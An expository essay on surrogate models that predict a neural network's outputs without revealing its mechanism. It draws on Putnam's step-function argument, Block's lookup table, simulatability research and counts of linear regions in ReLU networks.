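# Surrogate models that predict a neural network without revealing its mechanism

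## What does it mean to predict a network without knowing how it works?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The result can work very well even though nobody can explain in detail why. One response is to build a surrogate, which is a set of rules, a program or a second model that gives the same outputs as the network, or nearly the same. A good surrogate lets people predict what the network will output, but it may not show them how the network produces that output. This difference is an old concern in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a finite set of rules can simulate any bounded physical system, though the rules need not give a perspicuous description of the system,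 one that lets a person see how its parts fit together.

### Two networks with the same outputs

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each value it receives by the weight on the connection, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and applies a fixed function to the sum. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The units are arranged in layers. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The input layer receives the pixel values, hidden layers in the middle extract features, and the output layer gives the predicted digit. Such a network usually produces ten output scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score.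 A network with more than one hidden layer is called "deep", as in *Deep opacity and AI* (2025).

Two networks with a few weights each, small enough to check by hand, are enough to show the difficulty. Each takes a number x and outputs its absolute value |x|, which is the number without any minus sign.

- Network A: output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- Network B: output = ReLU(2x) − x

Network A has two hidden units, one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs, and it adds their outputs. Network B has one hidden unit, which doubles positive inputs and turns negative inputs into zero. A direct connection also carries the input x to the output, where B subtracts it from the hidden unit's value.

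| Input x | A's two units | B's one unit | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |

A network's behaviour is the set of outputs it gives over a stated range of inputs. A and B have the same behaviour over all numbers, so one rule predicts both: output x if x is at least 0, and −x otherwise. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's, and this rule has perfect fidelity to both networks.

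Fidelity depends on the range of inputs: the shorter rule "output x" has perfect fidelity if no input is negative. Fidelity measures agreement with the network, not correctness. If training had gone slightly wrong and A gave 2.2 for an input of −2, the original rule would still give the correct absolute value, 2, so it would be a worse surrogate for the faulty network.

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, define a surrogate as a simpler model that emulates the input-output behaviour of a complex function, and they treat the network as a black box. They collected the predictions of whole families of networks and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions, to those predictions instead of to the correct answers. In one demonstration with groups of 50 randomly initialised networks, the surrogate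 reproduced the periodic outputs of networks whose units apply a sine function. It only partly succeeded with ReLU networks. It captured how the outputs rise and fall on either side of a sharp corner, like the one |x| has at zero, but the form that Li and colleagues had chosen for the surrogate could not produce the corner.

### Switching off a unit

A network's mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps that produce its outputs, and it includes what would happen if one of them were different. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow a similar definition from the philosopher Stuart Glennan, who describes a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. An investigator can learn about the parts by intervening, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal value and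 observing what happens.

If the first hidden unit is set to zero at x = 1, network A computes 0 + 0 and outputs 0, while network B computes 0 − 1 and outputs −1. The rule, which predicted both original networks perfectly, still gives 1, and it contains no information about which network it came from. With the unit off, A computes ReLU(−x) and B computes −x, so their outputs differ only when x is positive. An investigator who tested only x = −2 would see both networks output 2, as before, and would learn nothing about how they differ.

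Zhao and colleagues, who write about simulating societies, call a model "phenomenal" if it reproduces a pattern but holds no information about the mechanism behind it. They argue that such models cannot test counterfactual scenarios, although checking them against outcomes may be enough where people can observe those outcomes. The |x| rule suggests that this limit depends on the kind of counterfactual. The rule correctly predicts what both networks would output for any other input, such as 7 if x were 7 instead of 1. It cannot predict the effect of changing a unit, because it contains no units. Zhao and colleagues also quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which multiply numbers correctly by adding lengths, although most people do not multiply that way. The sticks would still be adequate for someone who wanted only the products.

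### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists met this problem when they began to write programs that imitated human thinking, because a program could solve the same puzzles as a person by a quite different method. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, describes the distinction they drew, following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Networks A and B are weakly equivalent to each other and to the rule, but their steps differ, so they are not strongly equivalent.

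Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from Owen Flanagan that resembles the two networks. A computer answers the inputs 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. An observer guesses the formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, which correctly predicts 727 for the input 7. The programmer then explains that the machine finishes each calculation by adding 2n − n instead of just n. Flanagan was inclined to accept both descriptions as explanations of what the computer does. Buller replies that they are rival hypotheses about the states between input and output, so a scientist who wants to know how the machine works cannot accept both. That seems right for anyone who wants to know the mechanism, but accepting both does no harm if they only need to predict the next answer.

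More outputs can't distinguish weakly equivalent procedures, so psychologists looked for other kinds of evidence. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits and then judged whether a particular digit had been on it. A search that stops when it finds the digit gives the same answers as one that always runs to the end of the list. But people took longer to answer when the list was longer, and the digit's position in the list made no difference, which suggests that they searched the whole list.

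Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to observe the steps more directly by having people think aloud. Dawson describes one person who spent twenty minutes on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit, and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon turned the words into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, then wrote a program of only 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the graph. That is much stronger evidence than a correct solution would have been, because the program also had to match the person's route and dead ends.

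Even a match of this kind leaves open which basic operations each system uses. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argued that every algorithm presupposes some set of basic operations, and that nobody can treat a program as strongly equivalent to a mental process without independent evidence of what those operations are in the mind. Such evidence is hard to get for the brain but readily available for A and B, whose operations are multiplication, addition, subtraction and ReLU. Anyone with the weights can follow each of them.

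There is still room to argue about how finely to compare the steps. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, considers recurrent networks, which feed their hidden values back in at the next moment. The hidden values at time t are

h_t = σ(W_H h_{t−1} + W_I x_t)

and the output is o_t = W_T h_t, where x_t is the input, each W is a table of weights and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU. A second network with a different number of hidden units, and therefore with different weights and different hidden values, can give the same outputs throughout. Ganesh argues that the two networks nevertheless pass through the same functional states, provided that one describes the states abstractly enough. His illustration is a pair of tollbooth circuits, one with feedback and one without, which both realise the same eight-state machine. A and B also look alike from a sufficient distance. The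 experiment at x = 1 pulls them apart all the same, and a notion of mechanism that takes in the effects of changing a part has to count that as a difference.

### Block's lookup table

A thinking person and a machine that only looks up stored replies can be weakly equivalent. Ned Block used this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A human typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a team of programmers who go through all of them and record every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one side talks sense. When a person types a sentence, a very simple machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations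 that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth, and so on for an hour. Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could reply sensibly to anything the person typed in that hour.

The obvious objection is the machine's size. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's talk needs about a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, since the view he attacks is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Hanoch Ben-Yami replies to Block differently in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

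The outcome of that dispute hardly matters for surrogates, because retrieval and calculation can give the same answers. A lookup table of |x| for the whole numbers from −100 to 100 has 201 entries and agrees with A and B on every one, although using it involves no addition and no check on whether a number is negative. The two-line rule still gives answers outside that range, where the table has none, so a table and a rule with the same fidelity on one range of inputs can differ beyond it.

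### Hidden, or visible and not understood

People call a network a black box either because its owner keeps the internals secret or because nobody can make sense of the internals even when they are open to inspection. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and mentions a tool that courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. The tool is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see inside it, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

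Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that nothing literally prevents an observer from looking inside most computing systems. Many deep networks are still hard to understand because they represent abstract properties of their surroundings in ways that do not map neatly onto individual weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program the training procedure themselves, yet philosophers call the trained network opaque because nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that even to someone with full access to the learning process, it remains obscure why training leads to the network it does.

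Network A can illustrate both conditions. If it were sealed in a box that accepts and returns numbers, someone could still find the |x| rule by trying inputs, but they could not tell A from B, because that requires switching off a unit inside. If the box were opened, most people could make sense of the four weights within a minute. Opening the box on a network with billions of weights also allows its owner to make any intervention, but the owner then has to decide which weights to change and how to describe the result. A surrogate built from a network's inputs and outputs makes prediction possible when the weights are secret, but it is much less help to someone who already has the weights and cannot read them.

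### Simulability and simulatability

Simulability means that some finite procedure can predict a system's behaviour to a chosen accuracy, whether or not a human could carry it out. It differs from simulatability, a term from research on explaining AI models, which concerns what a person can do.

In the strictest sense of the term, from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) still uses this sense, and limits the depth of its decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) to satisfy it. Network A meets this standard easily. Block's machine fails it because no one could take in the table, even though the machine's behaviour is simulable by definition. Lipton also separates the size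 of a model from the work that one prediction takes, because a huge decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf. He concludes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, which matters for anyone who hopes to replace a network with rules.

More often, researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well people can predict a model's outputs when given an explanation of it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the two usual tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do with an altered input. Someone who knew the |x| rule would predict every output correctly in both tests, for both A and B, because even the counterfactual test changes only the input, not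 the network's units. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes simulatability from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation is consistent with the model's actual decision process.

Explanations do not reliably achieve even the more modest goal of helping people predict a model's behavior. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear improvements in only two cases. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, helped with tabular data, and their own prototype method helped in the counterfactual test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

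Tests with people are also slow, so some researchers now replace the person with a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one such model with each type of explanation and another without any, and compares how well they predict. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that a language model used as the predictor can predict without using the explanation, so a high score may depend little on what the explanation contained.

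## What did Putnam say about simulation and perspicuous description?

Hilary Putnam's *Much Ado About Not Very Much* appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Winter 1988 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Putnam, one of the issue's sceptics, asked whether AI had taught anyone anything important about the mind, and he was inclined to answer no.

Putnam first deals briefly with whether a computer could model the brain in principle, though most of the essay is about whether programmers would succeed in practice. He thinks the question of principle has a trivial answer in one sense, because "any physical system can be modeled as a computer". The three-sentence proof, in an endnote, shows only that a physical system can be simulated.

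### The argument from step functions

Endnote 7 has four premises:

- The system is finite in space and time.
- The person making the prediction wants it only to some chosen accuracy.
- The laws of motion are continuous, so nearly equal starting conditions lead to nearly equal results.
- The boundary parameters, meaning the conditions in which the system starts and operates, stay within a finite range.

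A step function stays at one value and then jumps to another, as postage does when a parcel crosses a weight limit. Putnam argues that a step function can predict the system's behaviour under one set of conditions to the chosen accuracy, and that a finite set of step functions can do so for all the conditions in the range. A recursive function, which a computer with enough time and memory could work out, therefore describes the behaviour. This means that an automaton, an abstract machine with fixed rules, can simulate the system.

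Putnam gives no example, but a cup of tea will do. Suppose that the tea starts at a temperature of s degrees, somewhere between 60 and 100, in a room at 20 degrees, and that after t minutes its temperature is

T = 20 + (s − 20)e^(−t/30)

Suppose someone wants to predict the tea's temperature at any moment in the first hour to within 5 degrees. They can sort the starting temperatures into ten 4-degree bands and use the middle of each band to represent the whole band. This adds at most 2 degrees of error, because two cups that start 2 degrees apart never get further apart. They can then divide each of the ten cooling curves into stretches in which the tea cools by no more than 6 degrees, and predict the midpoint of its temperature range throughout each stretch, which adds at most 3 degrees more. The first rule for the coolest band is "if the tea started between 60 and 64 degrees and less than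 4.6 minutes have passed, its temperature is 59". Each band needs between 7 and 12 such rules, for a total of 92.

"Rule set" is a gloss here. Putnam writes of step functions, but each step amounts to a rule with a condition and an output.

The tea example also shows the purpose of each premise. If the prediction had to be exact, no finite number of steps would be enough, because the tea passes through every temperature as it cools. If the tea could start at any temperature, no finite number of bands would be enough either. A finite list of steps also ends, so it cannot predict a system that keeps changing forever, such as an ideal pendulum. Continuity allows one cup to represent all the others in its band. A slightly weaker assumption would also work, because a system could jump at a few known points if a band ended at each jump.

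The premises don't limit the number of rules. Differences between cups of tea shrink with time, but in some systems small differences grow. If a small difference doubled every minute, it would be about 10^18 times as large after an hour, and the bands would have to be narrower by roughly that factor. The rule set would still be finite, but too large for anyone to store.

The equation states that tea cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and the room's, and the 92 rules leave this out. Anyone who knows it can work out what would happen in a colder room, which the rules don't cover. The rules could be extended, because the argument allows any condition with a finite range to count as a parameter, including the temperature of the room or the presence of a lid. A longer list would correctly predict that a lid slows the cooling, but it wouldn't show why.

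Endnote 7 is only about predicting behaviour. Putnam's *Representation and Reality*, from the same year, contains a different and more contested theorem about internal states: every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton.

### The tinker and the Master Program

Putnam's doubts about success in practice start from the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinker with a shop full of spare parts. The tinker tries out ideas, such as using a bicycle wheel in some other device. Most fail and a few succeed, so organisms end up with many arbitrary features. Putnam imagines this tinker as a programmer who adds one device or programming idea after another. Natural intelligence might then be the result of billions of bits of tinkering. The alternative is what he calls a Master Program, a single program that accounts for intelligence as a whole. He thought AI researchers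 had wavered between looking for one and accepting that their subject was "one damned thing after another".

Endnote 7 applies whether a brain runs a Master Program or a tinker put it together, because a finite set of step functions exists in either case. But we are more likely to find a description much shorter than the full list if the brain runs a Master Program. The 92 tea rules reduce to one equation because a single process lies behind all of them. If billions of separate fixes lie behind a person's behaviour, an accurate description might have to mention most of them.

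Putnam doubted that there is a Master Program mainly because of inductive reasoning, or learning from experience. Logicians have found rules that capture valid deduction, but nobody has found such rules for induction. A rule that only counted successful predictions would not be enough, because scientists accepted general relativity after very few. They also cared about its elegance, and Putnam thought no formal measure of elegance had shed light on real science.

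Putnam takes another difficulty from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as Putnam knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard has been able to speak Inuit. A crude rule of extrapolation would therefore predict that Ukuk, an Inuit speaker from Alaska, would lose the language on entering. Goodman answers that we have a better-established generalisation, that people do not lose a language by going somewhere new, and that it overrides the first. Putnam doubts that as a child he had any idea how often experience had confirmed either generalisation, yet he would have known not to draw the silly conclusion. He suspects that people may be born with a tendency to believe some of these things.

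Judging similarity raises the same suspicion. Knives are similar because people make them to cut or stab, not because they all look alike, so a machine would have to understand purposes to group them correctly. If each of these abilities depends on a different part of human nature, a general rule of learning will not replace them all.

Putnam concluded from this that without a Master Program "we may never get very far in terms of simulating human intelligence". He expected it would take generations of researchers just to write down the background knowledge people use. He thought it would be more exciting to build a machine that learned this knowledge as a child does, but he thought nobody had an interesting idea of how its general learning strategy would work.

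That forecast has not held up well. Language models now converse on almost any subject, and nobody had to find a Master Program first. Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to their weights, which is closer to the tinker's work than to a designer's. People can evidently build a simulation without a short description, although without one they may not be able to understand what they have built.

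### Dennett's gadget

The next article in the issue, Daniel Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), was a reply. Dennett begins his case with a debate at Tufts University in 1978, where Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor attacked AI and Roger Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Chomsky conceded that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of jerry-built devices, but said psychology would then not be interesting. He thought it would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or none at all. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, replied that psychology might turn out to be like engineering.

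Dennett calls these three possibilities the mind as crystal, as chaos and as gadget. A gadget is a designed object that people can analyse by asking what each part is for, even though it does not follow from deep mathematical laws. Some of its solutions are elegant and others are makeshift. Dennett accuses Putnam of merging the gadget with chaos by treating an "astronomically" disorderly mind as the only alternative to a Master Program. He argues that biology does not support such pessimism, since the biochemistry of reproduction, for example, mixes elegance with improvisation.

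Length alone does not determine whether a description is perspicuous. A description of the gadget would be long but still useful. A car's workshop manual runs to hundreds of pages, and no short formula could replace it, but a mechanic can use it to see how the car works.

Dennett also objects to Putnam's method. He says that philosophers answer doubts about an idea with more argument, while AI researchers say "Build it and see". Putnam had dismissed the idea of programming in all the information that a sophisticated human reasoner has, which was almost exactly what Douglas Lenat was attempting with CYC, a project to code millions of facts by hand. Dennett reports that most leading figures in AI shared Putnam's low opinion of CYC, so the disagreement was mainly about whether anyone could know its prospects in advance.

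Putnam left the text of his essay unchanged and answered in two endnotes. In endnote 8 he denies that he ever offered an a priori proof that AI must fail. That is fair, since even at his gloomiest he says only what "may" or "could" be so. In endnote 10 he says that evolution could have modified the mind an astronomical number of times and still have produced something partly hierarchical, with many principles to explain how the components function together. This concedes most of Dennett's view of the mind as a gadget. Putnam nevertheless calls it nonsense to describe the alternative to AI's success as "the mind as chaos". This is a little unfair to Dennett, who had complained that there was another alternative.

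At the end of endnote 10, Putnam considers what would follow if the mind looked like chaos when someone modelled it as a computer. In his view, the brain would not have turned out to be chaotic. Computation would just have failed to provide a "perspicuous formalism" for it. Dennett expected computational models to be the way to analyze the mind into its parts, whereas Putnam left room for a quite different kind of description to do better.

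In the essay, Putnam never discusses this remark together with the argument in endnote 7. The claim that a finite set of rules can simulate a system without being a perspicuous description of it comes from reading the two notes together. Both notes are part of a discussion of minds and brains, and neither mentions artificial neural networks. The main text does briefly mention "parallel distributed processing", the network research of the time, as a possible model for some mental processes.

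### The square peg

Putnam had distinguished prediction from explanation long before 1988, with an example about a wooden board. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, gives the dimensions from Putnam's 1975 version. The board has a round hole 1 inch in diameter and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side fits through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg is narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the round hole. The peg and the board are rigid, so neither gives way.

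A physicist who knew the state of every particle in the peg and the board could in principle deduce the same result. According to Putnam, that deduction would either not be an explanation or be a "terrible" one, because it would hide the shape and the rigidity among irrelevant details. He also preferred more general explanations, and the geometry applies to any rigid peg of that size, while the particle account covers only one arrangement of particles.

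Critics have doubted that this shows as much as Putnam wanted. Andrew Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), a response to a version Putnam published in 1973, points out that someone could accept the particle account as an explanation and deny only that it is revealing. Sober likewise distinguishes explaining too much from not explaining at all. Saying that the peg fits because it is green would cite something that plays no part in the result, whereas the particles do play a part. He gives the example of scientists who look for the harmful ingredients in smoke to learn why smoking causes cancer. Those ingredients would still be relevant even if they differed from one cigarette to another.

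Sober seems right about the word "explain", but his objection is much weaker against the idea of perspicuity, because a true account of every cause can still be impossible for a person to grasp.

The particle account and the 92 tea rules are also not perspicuous, for opposite reasons. The particle account includes the whole mechanism, and a sufficiently powerful calculator could use it to work out the effect of moving a single molecule, but it is too detailed for anyone to see what matters. The tea rules are easy to read but contain no mechanism. Similarly, a complete list of a neural network's weights is too detailed, and a set of rules fitted to its outputs contains no mechanism.

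When Putnam devised the peg example, he thought a computer program could be the right level at which to explain the mind. Ian Hacking described this view, functionalism, in a 1989 review of *Representation and Reality* for the London Review of Books. Different makes of computer, or a clerk with a pencil, can all work out the same tax bill through quite different physical events. Functionalists held that mental states are related to the brain in a similar way, so that the program, rather than the physics, explains the behaviour. The program had the role that geometry has for the peg. By 1988 Putnam had given functionalism up, partly because he had come to think the meaning of a person's words depends on the person's surroundings as well as on what is in their head. Endnote 10 allows that a program could be as unhelpful a description of the brain as a list of particles is of the peg, which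 is consistent with that change of mind.

### Wittgenstein's "perspicuous representation"

The word "perspicuous" also appears in Elizabeth Anscombe's English translation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. In section 122, Wittgenstein wrote that people often fail to understand because they lack a clear view of how they use their own words. A perspicuous representation produces the understanding "which consists in 'seeing connexions'", and he stressed the value of finding or inventing intermediate cases. In the next section, he wrote that a philosophical problem has the form "I don't know my way about". The trouble he had in mind resembles that of someone who has all of a network's weights but cannot make sense of them.

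But Wittgenstein was writing about language, and scholars disagree about what he meant. Martin (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Perspicuous Presentations and Grammatical Self-Knowledge*, compares three influential readings of the German phrase *übersichtliche Darstellung*. For Peter Hacker, it is an orderly table of the rules for using an expression, which a person can take in completely. Gordon Baker came to think it only has to bring out some neglected aspect of how people use a word, and need not itself be easy to survey. Hans Sluga takes it to be an easily grasped model that gives a partial view of something too complex to survey as a whole.

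These readings set very different standards when applied to a physical system. Hacker's would require a description that leaves nothing unclear, which would be hard to give for a brain or a network with billions of weights. A simple model that is right about some things and leaves out others would meet Sluga's. Martin rejects an assumption that all three share, that people need perspicuous representations because language is complex. He thinks the confusion arises because people get entangled in rules they made themselves. If he is right, Putnam's use of "perspicuous" is fairly different from Wittgenstein's, since a brain would be hard to survey even for someone with no such confusion.

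Another of Wittgenstein's remarks applies more easily to machines. In section 132 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he says he wants to bring order to people's knowledge of language for a particular purpose, and that this is "one out of many possible orders". A description of a machine can likewise be perspicuous for one purpose and not for another. The equation for the tea helps someone who wants to know how the tea cools, but not someone who wants to know why it tastes bitter.

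Putnam probably took the word "perspicuous" from Wittgenstein, but he does not say so in the essay. He cites *Philosophical Investigations* there only for the idea that things with the same name, such as games, may share no single feature. The word alone is weak evidence, because Dennett also uses it in the same issue, for the vocabulary that some AI researchers hoped to find for representing knowledge. Putnam's use of the full phrase "perspicuous representation" in 1992 is stronger evidence.

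### The 1992 version

The phrase appears in "The Project of Artificial Intelligence", the opening chapter of Putnam's *Renewing Philosophy* (1992), which began as one of his Gifford Lectures. Here Putnam gives both the argument and the distinction in the main text. The argument was one of his reasons for once thinking of a human being as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer. He argued that because people live for a finite time and others perceive their words and actions with limited accuracy, a finite set of recursive functions can predict everything a person says and does under all conditions in some finite range.

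Putnam now says that this argument "proves too much and too little". It proves too much because it applies to every physical system with a finite lifetime, and so shows nothing special about people. It proves too little because it fails to show that the simulation is "in any sense a perspicuous representation of the behavior of the system". In his example, an automaton could simulate the air around an aeroplane flying below the speed of sound, but it is perspicuous to represent that air as a continuous liquid.

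Air consists of molecules, so it is not continuous. The example implies that a perspicuous description can be false about fine structure as long as it is right about whatever matters for the purpose. This goes further than the peg example, where the geometrical description omitted the particles but was not false about them.

The argument assumes a finite life and a finite range of conditions, so it is too weak for theorists who want a computational model of human competence, meaning what people could do with endless time and memory. The restriction matters because, as Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981, the wave equation of classical physics can start from conditions that a Turing machine can compute and lead to a result that no Turing machine can. Putnam can allow for such systems because he asks only for approximate predictions over a finite time.

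Putnam then says that the interesting question is whether people are perspicuously representable as Turing machines, and that the only way to find out is to try to simulate human intelligence. This proposal is close to Dennett's "Build it and see". It also fits badly with the distinction Putnam has just drawn, because a simulation could succeed without being perspicuous. A language model that talked exactly like a person would not settle his question if nobody could understand how it worked. A successful simulation would be better evidence if its builders had based it on a description of the mind that they understood.

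Later in the Gifford Lectures chapter, in a part titled "The Mind as Chaos", Putnam answers Dennett again and argues that understanding does not require simulation either. People can come to understand the weather without predicting it any better than before. Someone who doubts that anybody will ever realistically simulate an economy over a long period need not give up on economics. Putnam also considers Gerald Edelman's theory that a process like natural selection shapes each individual brain. Even if scientists confirmed that theory, Putnam says, it would not by itself enable them to predict what conclusions a particular person would draw from experience, because those would depend on the similarities built into that person's brain and on that brain's own history of selection.

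## Does a finite set of rules always exist, and how large must it be?

Putnam's step-function argument applies to neural networks with almost no changes. The proof for networks is short and gives an upper bound on the number of rules needed for a chosen accuracy.

### A grid of rules

Suppose a network takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs one number, which never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input. Suppose we want to predict this output to within e.

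1. Divide the range of each input into n equal intervals, where n is L/(2e) rounded up. This divides the input space into n^d cells.
2. Run the network at the centre of each cell and record the output.
3. To predict the output anywhere else, find the cell and give its recorded output.

Each of a point's d numbers is within 1/(2n) of the corresponding number at the centre of its cell, and 1/(2n) is at most e/L. The true output therefore differs from the recorded one by at most L × e/L = e.

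Every ReLU network has a suitable L. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, and a unit can increase the largest difference in its inputs by at most a factor equal to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Multiplying together the largest such sum from each layer therefore gives a valid L, though often a larger one than necessary. For network A, which computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this method gives 1 × 2 = 2, although L = 1 would be enough.

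With L = 10 and e = 0.01, each input needs 500 intervals:

| Number of inputs | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 250,000 |
| 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels) | about 10^2116 |

The proof shows that this many rules are enough, not that they are necessary. A network that outputs ten times its first input and ignores the other 783 needs only 500. If the conditions can be arbitrarily complicated, 500 rules are enough for any network with L = 10. The outputs span a range of at most 10, which 500 bands of width 0.02 cover, so the first rule could be "if the network's output for this image is in the lowest band, predict the middle of that band". That list is useless because checking a condition means running the network. The number of rules is only meaningful if the conditions are easy to check, as they are for the cells of a grid.

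### Exact rules for ReLU networks

The grid predicts a constant output within each cell. If rules can give formulas instead, a finite rule set can predict a ReLU network exactly. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it reduces to one linear formula, such as 3x − 2y + 1. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions with one linear formula each. For example, the function |x| has two regions, with the formula −x where x is negative and x elsewhere.

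A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions, because each unit is either on or off. With one hidden layer and few inputs, the maximum is much lower. If there are two inputs, each unit switches on along a straight line across a plane. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the regions that such lines create. The tenth line, for example, crosses the other nine at most nine times. The crossings cut it into at most ten pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Ten units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, compared with 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of on and off. For n units and d inputs, the maximum is

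C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n.

For a 784-pixel image and one layer of 100 units, the formula gives 2^100, or about 10^30, rules. That is too many to store, but far fewer than the 10^2116 cells in the grid, and these rules are exact.

Depth increases the maximum number of pieces much faster than width does. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains this by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. Network A folds the number line at zero. It gives 3 and −3 the same value, so later layers treat them identically. Subtracting 1 from |x| and taking the absolute value again gives ||x| − 1|, which bends at −1, 0 and 1 and has four straight pieces. Subtracting 1/2 and folding again gives eight. Each fold takes two units and doubles the number of pieces, so 20 units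 in ten layers can make 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 units in one layer can make at most 21.

By Montúfar and colleagues' formula, a network with two inputs and two layers of ten units can produce at least 1,400 regions, whereas one layer of 20 units can produce at most 211. With ten layers of ten units, the number can reach at least 2 × 10^14, compared with at most 5,051 for one layer of 100. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) gives an upper bound by multiplying the maximum for each layer, which is 56 × 56 = 3,136 for two layers of ten units.

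A designer has to choose the weights carefully to get so many regions, and training does not seem to do this. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that typical networks stay far below the maximum before and during training, even on tasks where more regions would help. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates that, with 128 units per layer, the average number of regions rose from about 4,400 at depth 2 to about 7,100 at depth 4, while the theoretical upper bound rose from 66 million to more than 4 × 10^15.

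### Counting the regions

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a region in use. Some count the combinations of on and off units, and these can give different numbers for networks that compute the same function. Network A has three combinations, because both of its units are off when x is exactly 0, while network B, which computes |x| as ReLU(2x) − x, has two. Other definitions depend only on the function that the network computes. For three of those, Stargalla and colleagues prove that the regions are the smallest possible set of pieces, of the kind the definition allows, that covers the input space with one linear formula per piece, so no exact rule set of that form can have fewer rules.

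Finding this minimum is hard even for someone who has all the weights. For one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, so a fast method would also count the solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method. For two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard just to tell whether the network has more than one region or is equivalent to a single linear formula. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even estimate the number to within an exponential factor.

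A function can need many rules even when it has a short description. The function with ten folds needs 1,024 rules, but a short program can describe it by repeatedly taking the absolute value and subtracting a number that is halved each time.

### Networks as decision trees

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to arrange exact rules as a tree of yes-or-no questions. The first questions are whether each unit in the first layer is on. The answers determine which linear formula of the original input each unit in the second layer receives, so the questions about those units can also be written in terms of the input. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which holds the formula for the output.

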